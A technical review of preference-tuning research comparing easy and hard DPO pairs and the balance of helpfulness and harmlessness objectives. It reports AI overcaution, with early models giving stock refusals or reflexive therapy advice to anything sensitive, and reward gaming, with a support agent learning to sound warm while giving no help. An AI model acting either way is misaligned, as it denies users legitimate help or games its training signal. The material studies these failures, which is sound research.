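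When Pang and colleagues ran Selective DPO with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the benefit was less consistent. On Llama-3-8B, it raised the raw win rate from 16.8 to 30.4 percent, but the length-controlled rate fell from 9.4 to 8.9, so longer answers may account for the gain. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favors longer responses. On Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO won only 1.1 percent of comparisons, against 20.3 percent for ordinary DPO. A gap that large may be due more to poorly chosen settings than to the choice of pairs.

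Pang and colleagues measure difficulty by the rating gap, which doesn't depend on the model. They split UltraFeedback into three difficulty levels and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Both win rates were highest for the widest gaps and lowest for the narrowest. They also trained models on 2,000 tied pairs, where the label doesn't reflect a preference by the judge. Llama-3-8B's win rate fell from 10.2 percent before this training to 6.3 percent when both responses had high scores and 7.6 percent when both had low scores. Mistral-7B's rose slightly, from 1.2 percent to 2.4 and 1.9 percent, respectively. Narrow gaps may therefore harm some models more than others.

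The reward gap between two responses can also be too wide. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, constructed pairs with particular gaps instead of sorting existing pairs. A model wrote many responses to each prompt, and a reward model scored them. The scores roughly followed a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The researchers picked seven positions in this distribution, from the lowest score to the highest, and trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairings. The best pairs had a chosen response scoring near $\mu+2\sigma$ and a rejected one near $\mu-2\sigma$. Pairs with small gaps did poorly, and models trained on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses seemed to overfit.

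This affects the common practice of choosing the highest-scored response and rejecting the lowest-scored one. In a normal distribution, the highest and lowest of five samples are about 2.3$\sigma$ apart on average, while the highest and lowest of 100 are about 5$\sigma$ apart. The average gap reaches the best value, 4$\sigma$, at about 27 samples. A developer who collects more than that but keeps the same rule will therefore get gaps that are too wide.

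Errors in the scores could explain part of the advantage of easy pairs, because a judge who scores both responses slightly wrong will often reverse a close comparison but rarely a lopsided one. *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, by Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, removes this uncertainty by treating a reward model's scores as the truth. Easier pairs still consistently gave better results in reward models, DPO and GRPO. Training on the easiest 20 percent often matched or beat training on the full dataset. The advantage was largest for small models and remained when the researchers made the reward estimates noisy. Measurement error therefore can't be the whole explanation. However, some distinctions may be easier for a reward model than for people.

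### An experiment that favors hard pairs

In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin keep the hardest 10 percent of pairs, those with the smallest DPO margins (the "implicit reward gap" of the title). They compute the margins with a model that has already gone through preference tuning, then train a different model on the selected pairs. They did this for four datasets of 61,000 to 385,000 pairs, training both reward models and DPO models.

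| Dataset | Hardest 10% | Random 10% | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

These figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO. The hardest tenth beats a random tenth on all four datasets, but only by 0.9 to 1.3 points. Pang and colleagues report standard errors of roughly 0.4 to 1.8 points for win rates on the same benchmark, so no single difference is convincing, although all four favor the hardest tenth. A random tenth also comes close to the full set or beats it, which suggests that these datasets contain far more pairs than DPO needs. Choosing hard pairs therefore accounts for little of the tenfold saving in data.

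The results for reward models are clearer. A model trained on the hardest tenth of Skywork had an overall accuracy of 75.9 percent on RewardBench, compared with 71.9 for a random tenth and 78.1 for the full set. The hard pairs had longer responses than average, so the researchers also trained a model on the tenth with the longest responses. Its accuracy was 73.0 percent, so length could account for a little over a quarter of the gain over random selection.

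Qi, Xu and Jin justify their choice with the gradient weight $\sigma(-m)$, which they describe as largest when the margin is zero. That is true only if no margin is negative, but their method ranks pairs by signed margin and takes the most negative first. If the selecting model orders more than a tenth of the pairs wrongly, every selected pair is one it ordered wrongly. The experiment may therefore test pairs whose labels contradict an existing model more than it tests close calls.

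### How training can make the chosen response less likely

Even with correct labels, a hard pair can teach a model the wrong thing. The DPO loss depends only on how the probability of the chosen response changes relative to that of the rejected one, so training can reduce the loss while both probabilities fall, as long as the rejected response's falls by a larger proportion. Suppose the chosen response starts at 30 percent and the rejected one at 25. If they drop to 20 and 5 percent, the ratio rises from 1.2 to 4, and the loss goes down. But their combined probability falls from 55 to 25 percent, so other responses gain 30 percentage points.

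*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the chosen responses become less likely. This is harmless if the probability shifts to equally good responses, but it can be disastrous if it shifts to responses with the opposite meaning.

The gain can go to an opposite response because of how a language model chooses its next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model represents the text so far as a vector $h$, and it has a fixed vector $W_z$ for each token $z$. The token's score is $W_z\cdot h$, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. Now train the model to prefer one token, $+$, to another, $-$, and suppose that only $h$ changes. Each step moves $h$ in the direction $W_+-W_-$, so the score of any token $z$ changes in proportion to

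$$W_z\cdot(W_+-W_-)$$

Whatever the two tokens have in common cancels out in the subtraction. Suppose the model is learning to prefer "No" to "Never", and each token's vector has just two numbers. One measures how negative the answer is, and the other how ordinary it is as a reply. With invented values, a single large step has this effect:

| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
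|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 1) | 0 | 60% | 43% |
| Never | (2, 0) | −2 | 30% | 3% |
| Yes | (−1, 1) | +2 | 10% | 54% |

"No" is now about 15 times as likely as "Never", up from twice as likely, so the DPO loss has fallen. But "No" is less negative and more ordinary than "Never", and "Yes" is even more so. The model has learned to prefer "No" to "Never", but it now answers "Yes".

Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They trained each model on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement, and each answer was one token long. In every setting, the chosen answer's probability fell by at least 0.21 at some point during training. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Conflicts between training examples can't be the cause, because each model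 saw only one prompt.

For longer responses they derive a similarity score. Let $H_+$ be the sum of the model's hidden vectors over the chosen response, and $H_-$ the sum over the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

$$\text{CHES} = H_+\cdot H_- - \lVert H_+\rVert^2$$

Pairs with higher scores tend to lower the chosen response's probability more. A pair's score has the same form as the change in the score of "No" in the example, with the sign reversed. The vectors come from the model being trained, so the same pair can be risky for one model and safe for another.

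Displacement is especially worrying when the pairs teach refusal. Suppose the chosen response is a polite refusal and the rejected one is a curt refusal. Because both responses refuse, the pair teaches only politeness, which a polite answer to the dangerous request also has. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer certain refusals of unsafe requests, its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a set of such requests, dropped from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented the drop and worked better than adding a supervised term to the loss. In harmlessness data, then, pairs that are hard because their responses are similar can slow learning and even reverse the value the developer wanted.

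### Imitating the better response in a hard pair

Pang and colleagues attribute the harm from pairs with narrow rating gaps to displacement, and they propose a different use for those pairs. Their method, MixDPO, first applies DPO to the pairs with a rating gap of at least 0.5, from the widest gap to the narrowest. It then applies supervised fine-tuning to the 7,387 pairs with smaller gaps, training the model to imitate the chosen response and ignoring the rejected one. The fine-tuning loss goes down only if the chosen responses become more likely on average, so displacement can't occur on those pairs. Wrong labels also matter less. If both responses scored 8 out of 10, imitating either one is reasonable, while DPO would push the model away from a good answer.

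With Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, MixDPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 14.4 percent and a raw win rate of 36.7 percent, compared with 9.4 and 16.8 for ordinary DPO. On Arena-Hard, a test with more demanding requests, it scored 16.6 percent, below DPO's 20.4. MixDPO's results also depend heavily on where developers set the threshold. When Pang and colleagues raised it to 1.5, which sent about half of the pairs to the supervised phase, the raw win rate was 2.6 percent, well below the 10.2 percent the model had before any preference training.

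These results don't establish that hard pairs contain something easy pairs lack. Compared with dropping the hard pairs, the supervised phase mainly improved the length-controlled win rate, and Pang and colleagues note that it counteracts overlong responses. Briefly training the model to imitate good answers of any kind might do the same. The experiment closest to testing this swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next hardest, so that the supervised phase used the slightly easier pairs. The raw win rate fell to 30.3 percent, but the swap also sent the hardest pairs to DPO, which could have caused the fall on its own.

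Displacement may not be the main reason why narrow gaps hurt chat quality, either. Pang and colleagues tried four existing remedies for it on the same model and data, including three altered loss functions, and all four did worse than ordinary DPO. Removing the tenth of pairs with the highest CHES scores gave a raw win rate of 13.9 percent, and removing half gave 11.9 percent. If displacement were the main cause, at least one remedy should have helped, unless the researchers tuned them badly. The two responses were also less similar in wording in pairs with narrow rating gaps than in pairs with wide ones, although CHES measures similarity in the model's internal representations and could rank the pairs differently. A simpler explanation is that many labels on near-ties are arbitrary.

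### Easy for the judge but hard for the model

Much of the disagreement over easy and hard pairs comes from using one word for two measurements. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares the gap between an outside reward model's scores for the two responses with the margin that the model in training already has between them. Earlier work had recommended pairs with a large reward-model gap and also pairs with a small model margin. The paper shows that these recommendations often conflict, because a pair with a large gap and a large margin looks valuable by the first measure and worthless by the second. *Less is More* (2025) finds that outside margins and the model's own margins are only weakly correlated, while the margins of a 1-billion and a 3-billion-parameter model agree closely.

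Taken together, the two measures give four cases:

| | The model's margin is small | The model's margin is large |
|---|---|---|
| **The judge sees a wide gap** | The label is clear and the model has yet to learn it | The model has already learned it |
| **The judge sees a narrow gap** | The label is doubtful or the distinction is fine | The model is confident about a close call |

Selecting pairs that are easy for the judge and selecting pairs that are hard for the model can both improve on random selection, because both methods keep the pairs that are easy for the judge but hard for the model (top left). The first method discards the bottom row, and the second discards the right-hand column.

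Huang and colleagues select for that case by subtracting the absolute size of the model's margin from the absolute size of the reward-model gap and keeping the pairs with the largest difference. Training on the top 40 percent by this measure gave better results for Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B than selecting by the gap or the margin alone. The absolute values guard against wrong labels. In one pair, the reward model preferred an incorrect answer by 6.2 points, while the language model preferred the correct one by 5.5. Ordinary subtraction would give this mislabeled pair a very high score of 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average. With absolute values, it scores 0.7, below that measure's average of about 1.3. However, the method also passes over correctly labeled pairs on which the model is confidently wrong.

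### A conflict that the two measures don't resolve

Qi, Xu and Jin reach the opposite conclusion from Gao and colleagues, though both groups use a language model's own margin. The DPO loss rises as the margin falls, so if the same model scored the pairs, those with the smallest signed margin would also have the highest loss. Qi, Xu and Jin would then keep the same tenth of the pairs that Gao and colleagues most want to remove.

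However, Gao and Qi used different models to score the pairs. Gao's helper models had trained on the other half of the same dataset, so they had already learned its general patterns. The pairs they still got wrong would tend to be mislabeled, peculiar or beyond their ability. Qi's selecting model came from a separate training run. It may get a pair wrong because it never learned something the dataset teaches, and such a pair could be useful to a new model.

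When pairs are selected because a model disagrees with their labels (a negative margin), the share that is mislabeled also depends on the model's accuracy. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) cites an estimate that 20 to 40 percent of preference data is noisy. Suppose 20 percent of the labels in a dataset are wrong, and a model prefers the truly better response in 90 percent of pairs, whatever the label. It will disagree with the label on 18 percent of the dataset because the label is wrong and on 8 percent because the model is wrong, so 69 percent of the pairs with negative margins are mislabeled. If the model is right only 70 percent of the time, the share falls to 37 percent, and most of the selected pairs are labeled correctly.

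This calculation also shows the limits of Gao's test for wrong labels. The test flipped the labels on the hardest 40 percent of the Argilla pairs. If 37 percent of those labels were wrong, flipping them all would leave 63 percent wrong, so the test rules out that most of the hard pairs are mislabeled, but a large minority could be. Gao and colleagues got better evidence by flipping only the UltraFeedback labels that contradicted a strong reward model's scores. This raised Mistral-7B's win rate from 12.5 to 13.1 percent, while dropping the hard half raised it to 28.9 percent. Wrong labels that the reward model could detect therefore explain little of the harm.

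Qi, Xu and Jin's method outperformed Selective DPO in their tests, but that doesn't settle whether models learn more from easy pairs or hard ones. They limited every method to 10 percent of the data, and Gao and colleagues had found that keeping too few easy pairs lowers performance. They also describe Selective DPO as choosing pairs by policy margin and reward-model uncertainty, which isn't how Gao and colleagues define it. A decisive experiment would score one dataset with both kinds of selecting model, train the same target model on equal numbers of pairs from each end of each ranking, and check a sample of the labels by hand.

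### Why the best pairs depend on the model

Some pairs are hard only because the model is small. Gao's larger models could learn from more of the hard pairs than the smaller models could, and Wibisono and colleagues found that easy pairs helped small models most. If the trend continues, developers would have little reason to discard correctly labeled hard pairs when training the largest models. But Gao's evidence comes from three sizes of one model family, the largest with 14 billion parameters, and the leading models of 2026 are far larger.

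Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, measure a pair's usefulness more directly than by difficulty. They estimate its influence, which is how much a small training step on that pair would reduce the loss on a separate validation set. In simplified form, this is the product of two gradients:

$$\text{influence}(d) \;\approx\; \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}\cdot\nabla_\theta\,\ell(d)$$

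Here $\ell(d)$ is the loss on pair $d$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}$ is the average loss on the validation pairs. The influence is positive if learning the pair would lower the validation loss, and negative if it would raise it.

Zhang and colleagues computed this for 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs and two small models, sorted the pairs into thirds, and continued training on each third. Training on the third with the lowest influence made the models worse on new pairs, even though they learned to fit the training pairs. With the highest third, the average margin on test pairs kept growing, but after a while the loss rose too. A few test pairs had gained enormous margins, which hardly reduce the loss further, while the margins on many others had shrunk. Only the middle third steadily improved the models.

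Computing influence for 5,000 pairs took about ten hours on a 1-billion-parameter model, so Zhang and colleagues replaced it with two scores that are faster to compute. One is the model's DPO margin after a short period of training, and the other is how much lower the pair's loss is for a copy of the model trained on the validation set. They kept pairs in the middle range of both scores, which excluded the easiest and the hardest pairs. After training on these pairs, 64 percent of the data, Llama-3.1-8B beat its earlier version in 87.1 percent of AlpacaEval comparisons, compared with 78.4 percent after training on all pairs and 61.2 percent after training on only the discarded ones. Qwen3-8B improved from 63.9 to 71.5 percent.

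The selected sets overlapped more between models of the same family than between models of different families. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a pair's quality depends on the model as well as the data, so a pair that helps one model may harm another. This can be consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that different models learn pairs in much the same order, because models can share a ranking and still differ in how far down it they can go before the pairs stop helping. The order also isn't completely shared, since Gao and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with a ranking from 3-billion-parameter helpers than with one from helpers of its own size.

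### Better chat answers and learned values

Nearly all of these win rates measure how often a judge model picks a model's answers to general requests. A model can win more often because its explanations are clearer, its lists are tidier or its answers are longer, even if its positions on moral questions haven't changed. An advantage for easy pairs on AlpacaEval 2 therefore doesn't show that easy pairs teach values better.

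The few results on narrower tests don't all favor easy pairs. Reward models that Qi, Xu and Jin trained on the hardest tenth of each of four datasets were 1.4 to 4.3 points more accurate on RewardBench's safety pairs than models trained on the full set. They were less accurate on reasoning pairs for all four datasets. An overall score would partly hide these opposite effects.

Pang and colleagues also tested their models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Mistral-7B scored 42.9 before preference training and 53.1 after ordinary DPO, but only 46.0 after Selective DPO. MixDPO, which keeps the hard pairs but trains on them differently, scored 52.1. On Llama-3-8B, DPO and Selective DPO were almost equal, at 53.5 and 53.9. The Mistral result may be a quirk of one training run. If it holds up, dropping the harder half of a general dataset can remove much of the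 truthfulness a model gains from preference training.

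## What happens when an objective with easy pairs is trained alongside one with hard pairs?

The objective with the easier pairs did better in several experiments and worse in others, but the datasets usually differed in more than difficulty. In early work on chat models at Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected the comparisons that became HH-RLHF, which they described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For helpfulness, paid workers asked a model for assistance and chose the better of two responses at each turn. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model and chose the worse response.

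The researchers trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the mix from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10 percent. Models trained on only one objective scored far below the 50 percent expected from guessing on the other, so they had learned preferences that conflicted with it. For example, a model that has learned to prefer fuller answers will also prefer them when someone asks for help planning a bank robbery.

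Reward models trained on both kinds of data could learn both objectives, and the larger ones depended less on the exact proportions. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10, helpfulness accuracy fell by 7.4 percent in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5 percent in one with 52 billion. They suggest that a model may first classify the request and then score the response accordingly, and that larger models do this better. Doing this reduces the need to compromise between the objectives. Adding an objective also doesn't always create a conflict. When the researchers mixed in comparisons of summaries, large reward models did equally well on the summaries and on the original data.

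Uneven difficulty became a problem in the reinforcement-learning stage. Many early models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. A reply like "I can't answer that" probably earns a very good harmlessness score, and a model only has to recognize harmful requests to use it, while being helpful takes many more skills.

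Ease of learning may not be the only cause. Because the workers had picked the worse response, the data contained little about excellent replies to dangerous requests, such as those that explain the harm and try to talk the person out of it. The researchers partly corrected the imbalance with a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

### One objective after the other

Bai and colleagues didn't measure how difficult each objective's pairs were. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues came closer to doing so in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* by recording how strongly a model learned each objective alone before adding a second. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one objective and then another, using four datasets and both orders. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices called adapters. The adapters made up about 1 percent of the parameters.

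Accuracy after each stage is the share of held-out pairs with a model margin above zero, where the margin is always measured relative to the original model. A pair with a margin of exactly zero counts as half. The original model has a margin of zero on every pair, so it scores 50 percent.

| Dataset | Objective | Margin after training on it first | Accuracy at that point | Accuracy after training on the other objective |
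|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | 14.07 | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | 0.62 | 67.3% | 57.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | 4.05 | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | 0.93 | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | 0.93 | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | 0.73 | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | 8.20 | 85.1% | 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | 5.33 | 82.4% | 84.1% |

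PKU-SafeRLHF has the largest difference in difficulty between the two objectives' pairs. Many of its harmlessness pairs compare a refusal with a clearly unsafe answer, which makes them easy. Harmlessness held up when helpfulness was trained after it, and its margin grew to 16.93. Helpfulness reached 67.3 percent accuracy when trained alone, but fell to 57.4 percent after harmlessness training. Reversing the order made little difference to the final model. Helpfulness ended at only 58.7 percent when it was trained last, and harmlessness ended above 95 percent in both orders.

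The average helpfulness margin rose from 0.62 to 1.23 during harmlessness training, even as accuracy fell. This can happen when some pairs gain very large margins while many others drop below zero. Measured per token, the margin rose for 51.3 percent of the helpfulness pairs and fell for nearly all the rest. Harmlessness training therefore seems to have moved the helpfulness pairs up and down almost evenly, rather than consistently against helpfulness, by amounts large enough to outweigh the small gains from the first stage. An easy objective could damage a hard one in this way even if the two don't conflict.

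HelpSteer2, a public set of responses rated from 0 to 4 on several qualities, fits the same pattern less strongly. Verbosity, which the model learned far more easily than coherence, lost 6.0 points, while coherence lost 9.0. But losses can be unequal even without a difference in ease. On HH-RLHF, the model learned the two objectives about equally well, yet helpfulness lost 10.7 points and harmlessness only 5.6. Something else about the data must cause that difference, and it could affect the losses in the other datasets too.

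The objectives in HH-RLHF conflict. Training on harmlessness alone lowered helpfulness accuracy to 38.1 percent, and training on helpfulness alone lowered harmlessness accuracy to 41.1 percent, much as Bai and colleagues had found with reward models. The objectives in UltraFeedback support each other. Training on honesty alone brought instruction-following accuracy to 85.8 percent, slightly higher than training on instruction following itself did. A difference in difficulty can do little harm when two objectives reward the same responses.

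### Which pairs changed, and what the gradients show

An average may not show which pairs a model forgets. Bhandari and colleagues divided each objective's held-out pairs into quarters by their per-token margin after the first stage. Here, an "easy" pair is one for which the model already strongly preferred the chosen response.

Margins tended to change most for the easiest pairs, rising in some cases and falling in others. In HH-RLHF, harmlessness training lowered the margins of the easiest quarter of helpfulness pairs by 0.093 and left the hardest quarter unchanged. In PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness training raised harmlessness margins in every quarter, from 0.032 for the hardest pairs to 0.151 for the easiest. The contrast was greatest in UltraFeedback, where the easiest honesty pairs gained 1.027 and the hardest gained 0.019 when instruction following came second. Harmlessness in HH-RLHF was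 an exception to the pattern, because its two harder quarters lost the most.

Some decline among the easiest pairs is likely whatever the second objective is. A pair can reach the top quarter partly by chance in the first training run, and later training isn't designed to preserve that chance result. This effect could explain part of the loss in HH-RLHF, but not the gains in PKU-SafeRLHF and UltraFeedback.

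Bhandari and colleagues also checked whether the two objectives pulled the weights in opposite directions. At intervals during the second stage, they computed the cosine of the angle between the current objective's gradient and the earlier one's. The cosine is +1 when the same step is best for both objectives, and −1 when the step that best improves one most harms the other. The averages for the eight runs ranged from −0.007 to +0.028, so the gradients were almost at right angles. The researchers conclude that direct conflict probably isn't the main cause of the losses, and suggest gradual drift or unequal signal strength instead.

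In the UltraFeedback runs, the cosines between the two objectives' gradients were +0.004 and −0.001, although training on either objective greatly improved the other. The cosine seems to have missed this strong agreement, so it could have missed opposition too. This is probably because both gradients came from small batches, where the peculiarities of a few responses can outweigh what the pairs have in common. That noise can make two gradients look unrelated even when their averages over many batches are related.

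A wide margin may reflect the length of the responses as well as the ease of the comparison, because margins add up log-probabilities over all the tokens in a response. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of every token in a 200-token rejected answer by 0.25 and leaves a short refusal unchanged. With the study's $\beta$ of 0.3, the margin is $0.3 \times 200 \times 0.25 = 15$, about the size of the harmlessness margin in PKU-SafeRLHF. If the answer had 40 tokens, the same change per token would give a margin of 3. Length may also affect the verbosity margin, since the more verbose response is usually longer.

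The training setup also has limits. Bhandari and colleagues used one model of 8 billion parameters, trained only adapters, and reported results from a single random seed. The number of weight updates per stage ranged from about 58 for coherence to 875 for the UltraFeedback objectives, which complicates comparisons between datasets. Most importantly, they trained the objectives in sequence, so the model saw no pairs from the first objective during the second stage, and nothing corrected any decline on the first objective. In a joint run, both sets of pairs keep correcting the model until the end.

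A preference that survives later training may still be easy to reverse. Im and Li trained models with DPO to agree with certain statements, then trained them again with the labels flipped. These models learned the reversed preference faster than the original model did, because the first round had moved the two kinds of statements farther apart in their representations. Harmlessness in PKU-SafeRLHF may have lasted only because the helpfulness pairs never contradicted it.

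### Both objectives at once

Joint training can favor harmlessness just as strongly. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) combined safety prompts from SafeRLHF with general prompts from HelpSteer2. They used a Llama-3 model to generate 16, 32 or 64 responses to each prompt. They chose the safe response with the highest reward-model score and rejected the unsafe response with the lowest. If every response was safe, they rejected the lowest-scoring one. This produced very wide gaps between the chosen and rejected responses.

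After DPO on both sets together, the model gave harmless responses to 99.4–99.6 percent of the harmful requests in AdvBench, up from 46.7 percent. Its helpfulness win rate was only 53–54 percent, compared with 50 for the starting model. Training on helpfulness data alone raised the win rate to 68.3 percent, so joint training achieved less than a quarter of that gain.

Huang, Lin and colleagues attribute the imbalance to prompts that serve a single purpose. When someone asks only for something dangerous, a model has little opportunity to be both safe and useful. More than 30 percent of responses to the pure safety prompts received the lowest helpfulness score, and generating 64 responses instead of 16 didn't produce more helpful ones. The model can satisfy the safety pairs with a stock refusal that contains almost no information, and this habit makes it less helpful elsewhere.

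Their remedy, MORA, rewrites safety prompts so that each contains a harmless request and a dangerous one. A good response must help with the first and decline the second. When 5,856 of these prompts replaced the pure safety data and UltraFeedback served as the helpfulness set, a jointly trained model was harmless 96.5 percent of the time and had a helpfulness win rate of 79.1 percent. The result supports their explanation, although MORA also changes how the researchers select responses.

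But single-purpose prompts don't always favor safety. In the same study, plain DPO on SafeRLHF and UltraFeedback produced a model that was helpful but often unsafe. *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for Mistral-7B trained on 30,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and 30,000 from PKU-SafeRLHF. The paper also tests IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin on every pair instead of widening the margins without limit.

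| Study | Mixture | Method | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Lin and colleagues | SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2 | DPO, widest gap among 16 responses | 99.5% | 54.4% |
| Huang, Lin and colleagues | SafeRLHF and UltraFeedback | DPO | 56.2% | 71.1% |
| Huang, Lin and colleagues | SafeRLHF and UltraFeedback | DPO, widest gap | 94.0% | 70.1% |
| Zhang, Torr and colleagues | PKU-SafeRLHF and UltraFeedback | DPO | 39.7% | 14.7% |
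| Zhang, Torr and colleagues | PKU-SafeRLHF and UltraFeedback | IPO | 89.8% | 13.2% |

The two studies measured helpfulness differently, so the win rates are comparable only within each study.

Easy pairs don't guarantee that a model will learn the objective they are meant to teach when it is also trained on another. When Zhang, Torr and colleagues used DPO on the safety data alone, 96.9 percent of responses were harmless. Adding an equal number of helpfulness pairs reduced this to 39.7 percent, even though the safety pairs came from PKU-SafeRLHF, which had by far the easiest pairs in the sequential experiments.

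Switching from DPO to IPO raised the harmless share by 50 points on the same data, possibly because DPO gives a pair less weight as its margin widens. The easy safety pairs may therefore have lost most of their influence early, so that the helpfulness pairs dominated the rest of training. But IPO also stops increasing a pair's margin once it reaches the target, so DPO's declining weights can't fully explain the difference.

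The second and third rows of the table provide the closest comparison between harder and easier pairs with the same objectives. Choosing the pairs with the widest reward gap raised harmlessness by 38 points and lowered helpfulness by about one point. This would fit the idea that safety gains more than helpfulness from easier pairs. But the selection widened the gaps for both objectives, and the responses probably differed in other ways.

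How batches are drawn can also shift the balance between safety and helpfulness. Zhang, Torr and colleagues tested a version of their method with equal numbers of safety and helpfulness pairs in every batch, and with batches drawn at random from the combined data. The equal batches gave 92.9 percent harmless responses and the random ones 88.8 percent. Since the two sets were the same size, random batches would have been nearly balanced anyway, so the four-point difference may be partly ordinary variation between runs.

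### Easy objectives inside a combined score

In the mixtures above, each pair came from a dataset for one objective. Developers can also score every response on several objectives and add the scores, in which case an easy objective can determine which response is preferred. *MINT* (Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a support agent that learns to sound warm while giving no real help. Suppose one response scores 0.9 for warmth and 0.2 for useful advice, while another scores 0.5 for both. The first has the higher total (1.1 against 1.0), so training would favor it.

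Tu and colleagues rank responses by their lowest score, which puts balanced responses first, and then apply ordinary DPO. In conversations that called for emotional support, this raised the score on the weaker objective from 0.37 to 0.64. The benefit was larger when the starting model was more unbalanced.

Adjusting the weights in the sum may not be enough. *GDPO* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning with several rewards, reports that a model often maximizes a much easier reward regardless of the weight the developer gives it. It is more reliable to grant the easy reward only when the response passes a threshold on the harder one. Once the easy reward no longer dominates, changing the weights has more of the intended effect.

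*Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) uses the term "gradient domination" for a similar problem within a single preference loss. One cause is gradient starvation, in which an easy quality leaves little training signal for the others. Another is that a quality the model already distinguishes well can produce larger gradients than the rest. The proposed solution is to leave out individual qualities at random during training, so the same one can't dominate every time.

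All three works study objectives that apply to the same responses. They make it more plausible that easy objectives crowd out hard ones, but an easy dataset does not necessarily have the same effect on a harder dataset with its own prompts.

### More pairs or easier pairs

A larger dataset can dominate a mixture even when its pairs are no easier. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, show this with simulated users who have different goals but share safety rules. In one task, most users want a robot to stay still and the others want it to move fast, but all want it to avoid certain areas. The majority supplied ten times as many comparisons as the minority. A single reward model trained on all the comparisons overvalued the majority's goal but still scored safe behavior above unsafe behavior.

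Lin and Brown prove why safety survives. If the penalty for unsafe behavior is large enough to outweigh any user's other goals, all users prefer every safe behavior to every unsafe one. With unlimited data, the reward model then does too, whatever each group's share. On questions that divide the users, a large enough group can determine the whole ranking. Suppose there are $T$ possible behaviors, and for any two that the users disagree about, group $k$ ranks at least $N$ others between them. The reward model's ranking matches that of group $k$ exactly if the group's share of the data, $p_k$, satisfies

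$$p_k > \frac{T-1}{N+T}$$

With 11 behaviors, a share above 91 percent guarantees this result when $N = 0$, and a share above 67 percent is enough when $N = 4$. The guarantee therefore requires a smaller majority when the group ranks the disputed behaviors far apart.

Unequal numbers of pairs can't explain the PKU-SafeRLHF results, because Bhandari and colleagues used up to 9,000 training pairs for each objective. When one objective dominates in another mixture, a developer should check whether it has more pairs before concluding that difficulty is the cause. Lin and Brown worked mainly with simulated robots, and their language test had only one query and three types of response, so their exact thresholds may not apply to chat models.

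### An experiment that would isolate difficulty

No published experiment appears to vary only the difficulty of the pairs across two objectives while holding their number, length and label noise fixed. Im and Li's joint training runs come closest. Each behavior had 500 statements that fit it and 500 that didn't, and every answer was "Yes" or "No", so neither the amount of data nor the length of the answers could favor one behavior. But the behaviors also differed in topic. In the runs with the largest difference in priority, one was "risk seeking" and the other was pretending to want to help humans. The model may have learned one faster because it already knew more about its topic.

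Researchers can separate difficulty from topic by building an easy and a hard set of pairs for each objective and training on all four combinations. For harmlessness, an easy pair could contrast a careful answer with a plainly dangerous one, and a hard pair could contrast the same answer with one that omits a single warning. For helpfulness, the rejected response could be useless in the easy version and slightly less thorough in the hard version. For each objective, the easy and hard sets would share prompts and chosen responses and differ only in the rejected responses.

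After training, the researchers would test each model on new prompts where the objectives conflict, such as the request from someone locked out of their own house, and count how often it leans toward caution. The results might look like these invented figures:

| | Easy helpfulness pairs | Hard helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy harmlessness pairs** | 60% | 72% |
| **Hard harmlessness pairs** | 46% | 58% |

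When the two objectives' pairs are equally difficult, the model leans toward caution about 59 percent of the time, which reflects the objectives themselves. This rises to 72 percent when only the harmlessness pairs are easy and falls to 46 percent when only the helpfulness pairs are easy. Making one objective's pairs easier therefore has an average effect of 13 points, half the difference between 72 and 46. If difficulty had no effect, the percentages would all be about equal. If hard pairs had more influence than easy ones, the 72 and 46 percent results would be reversed.

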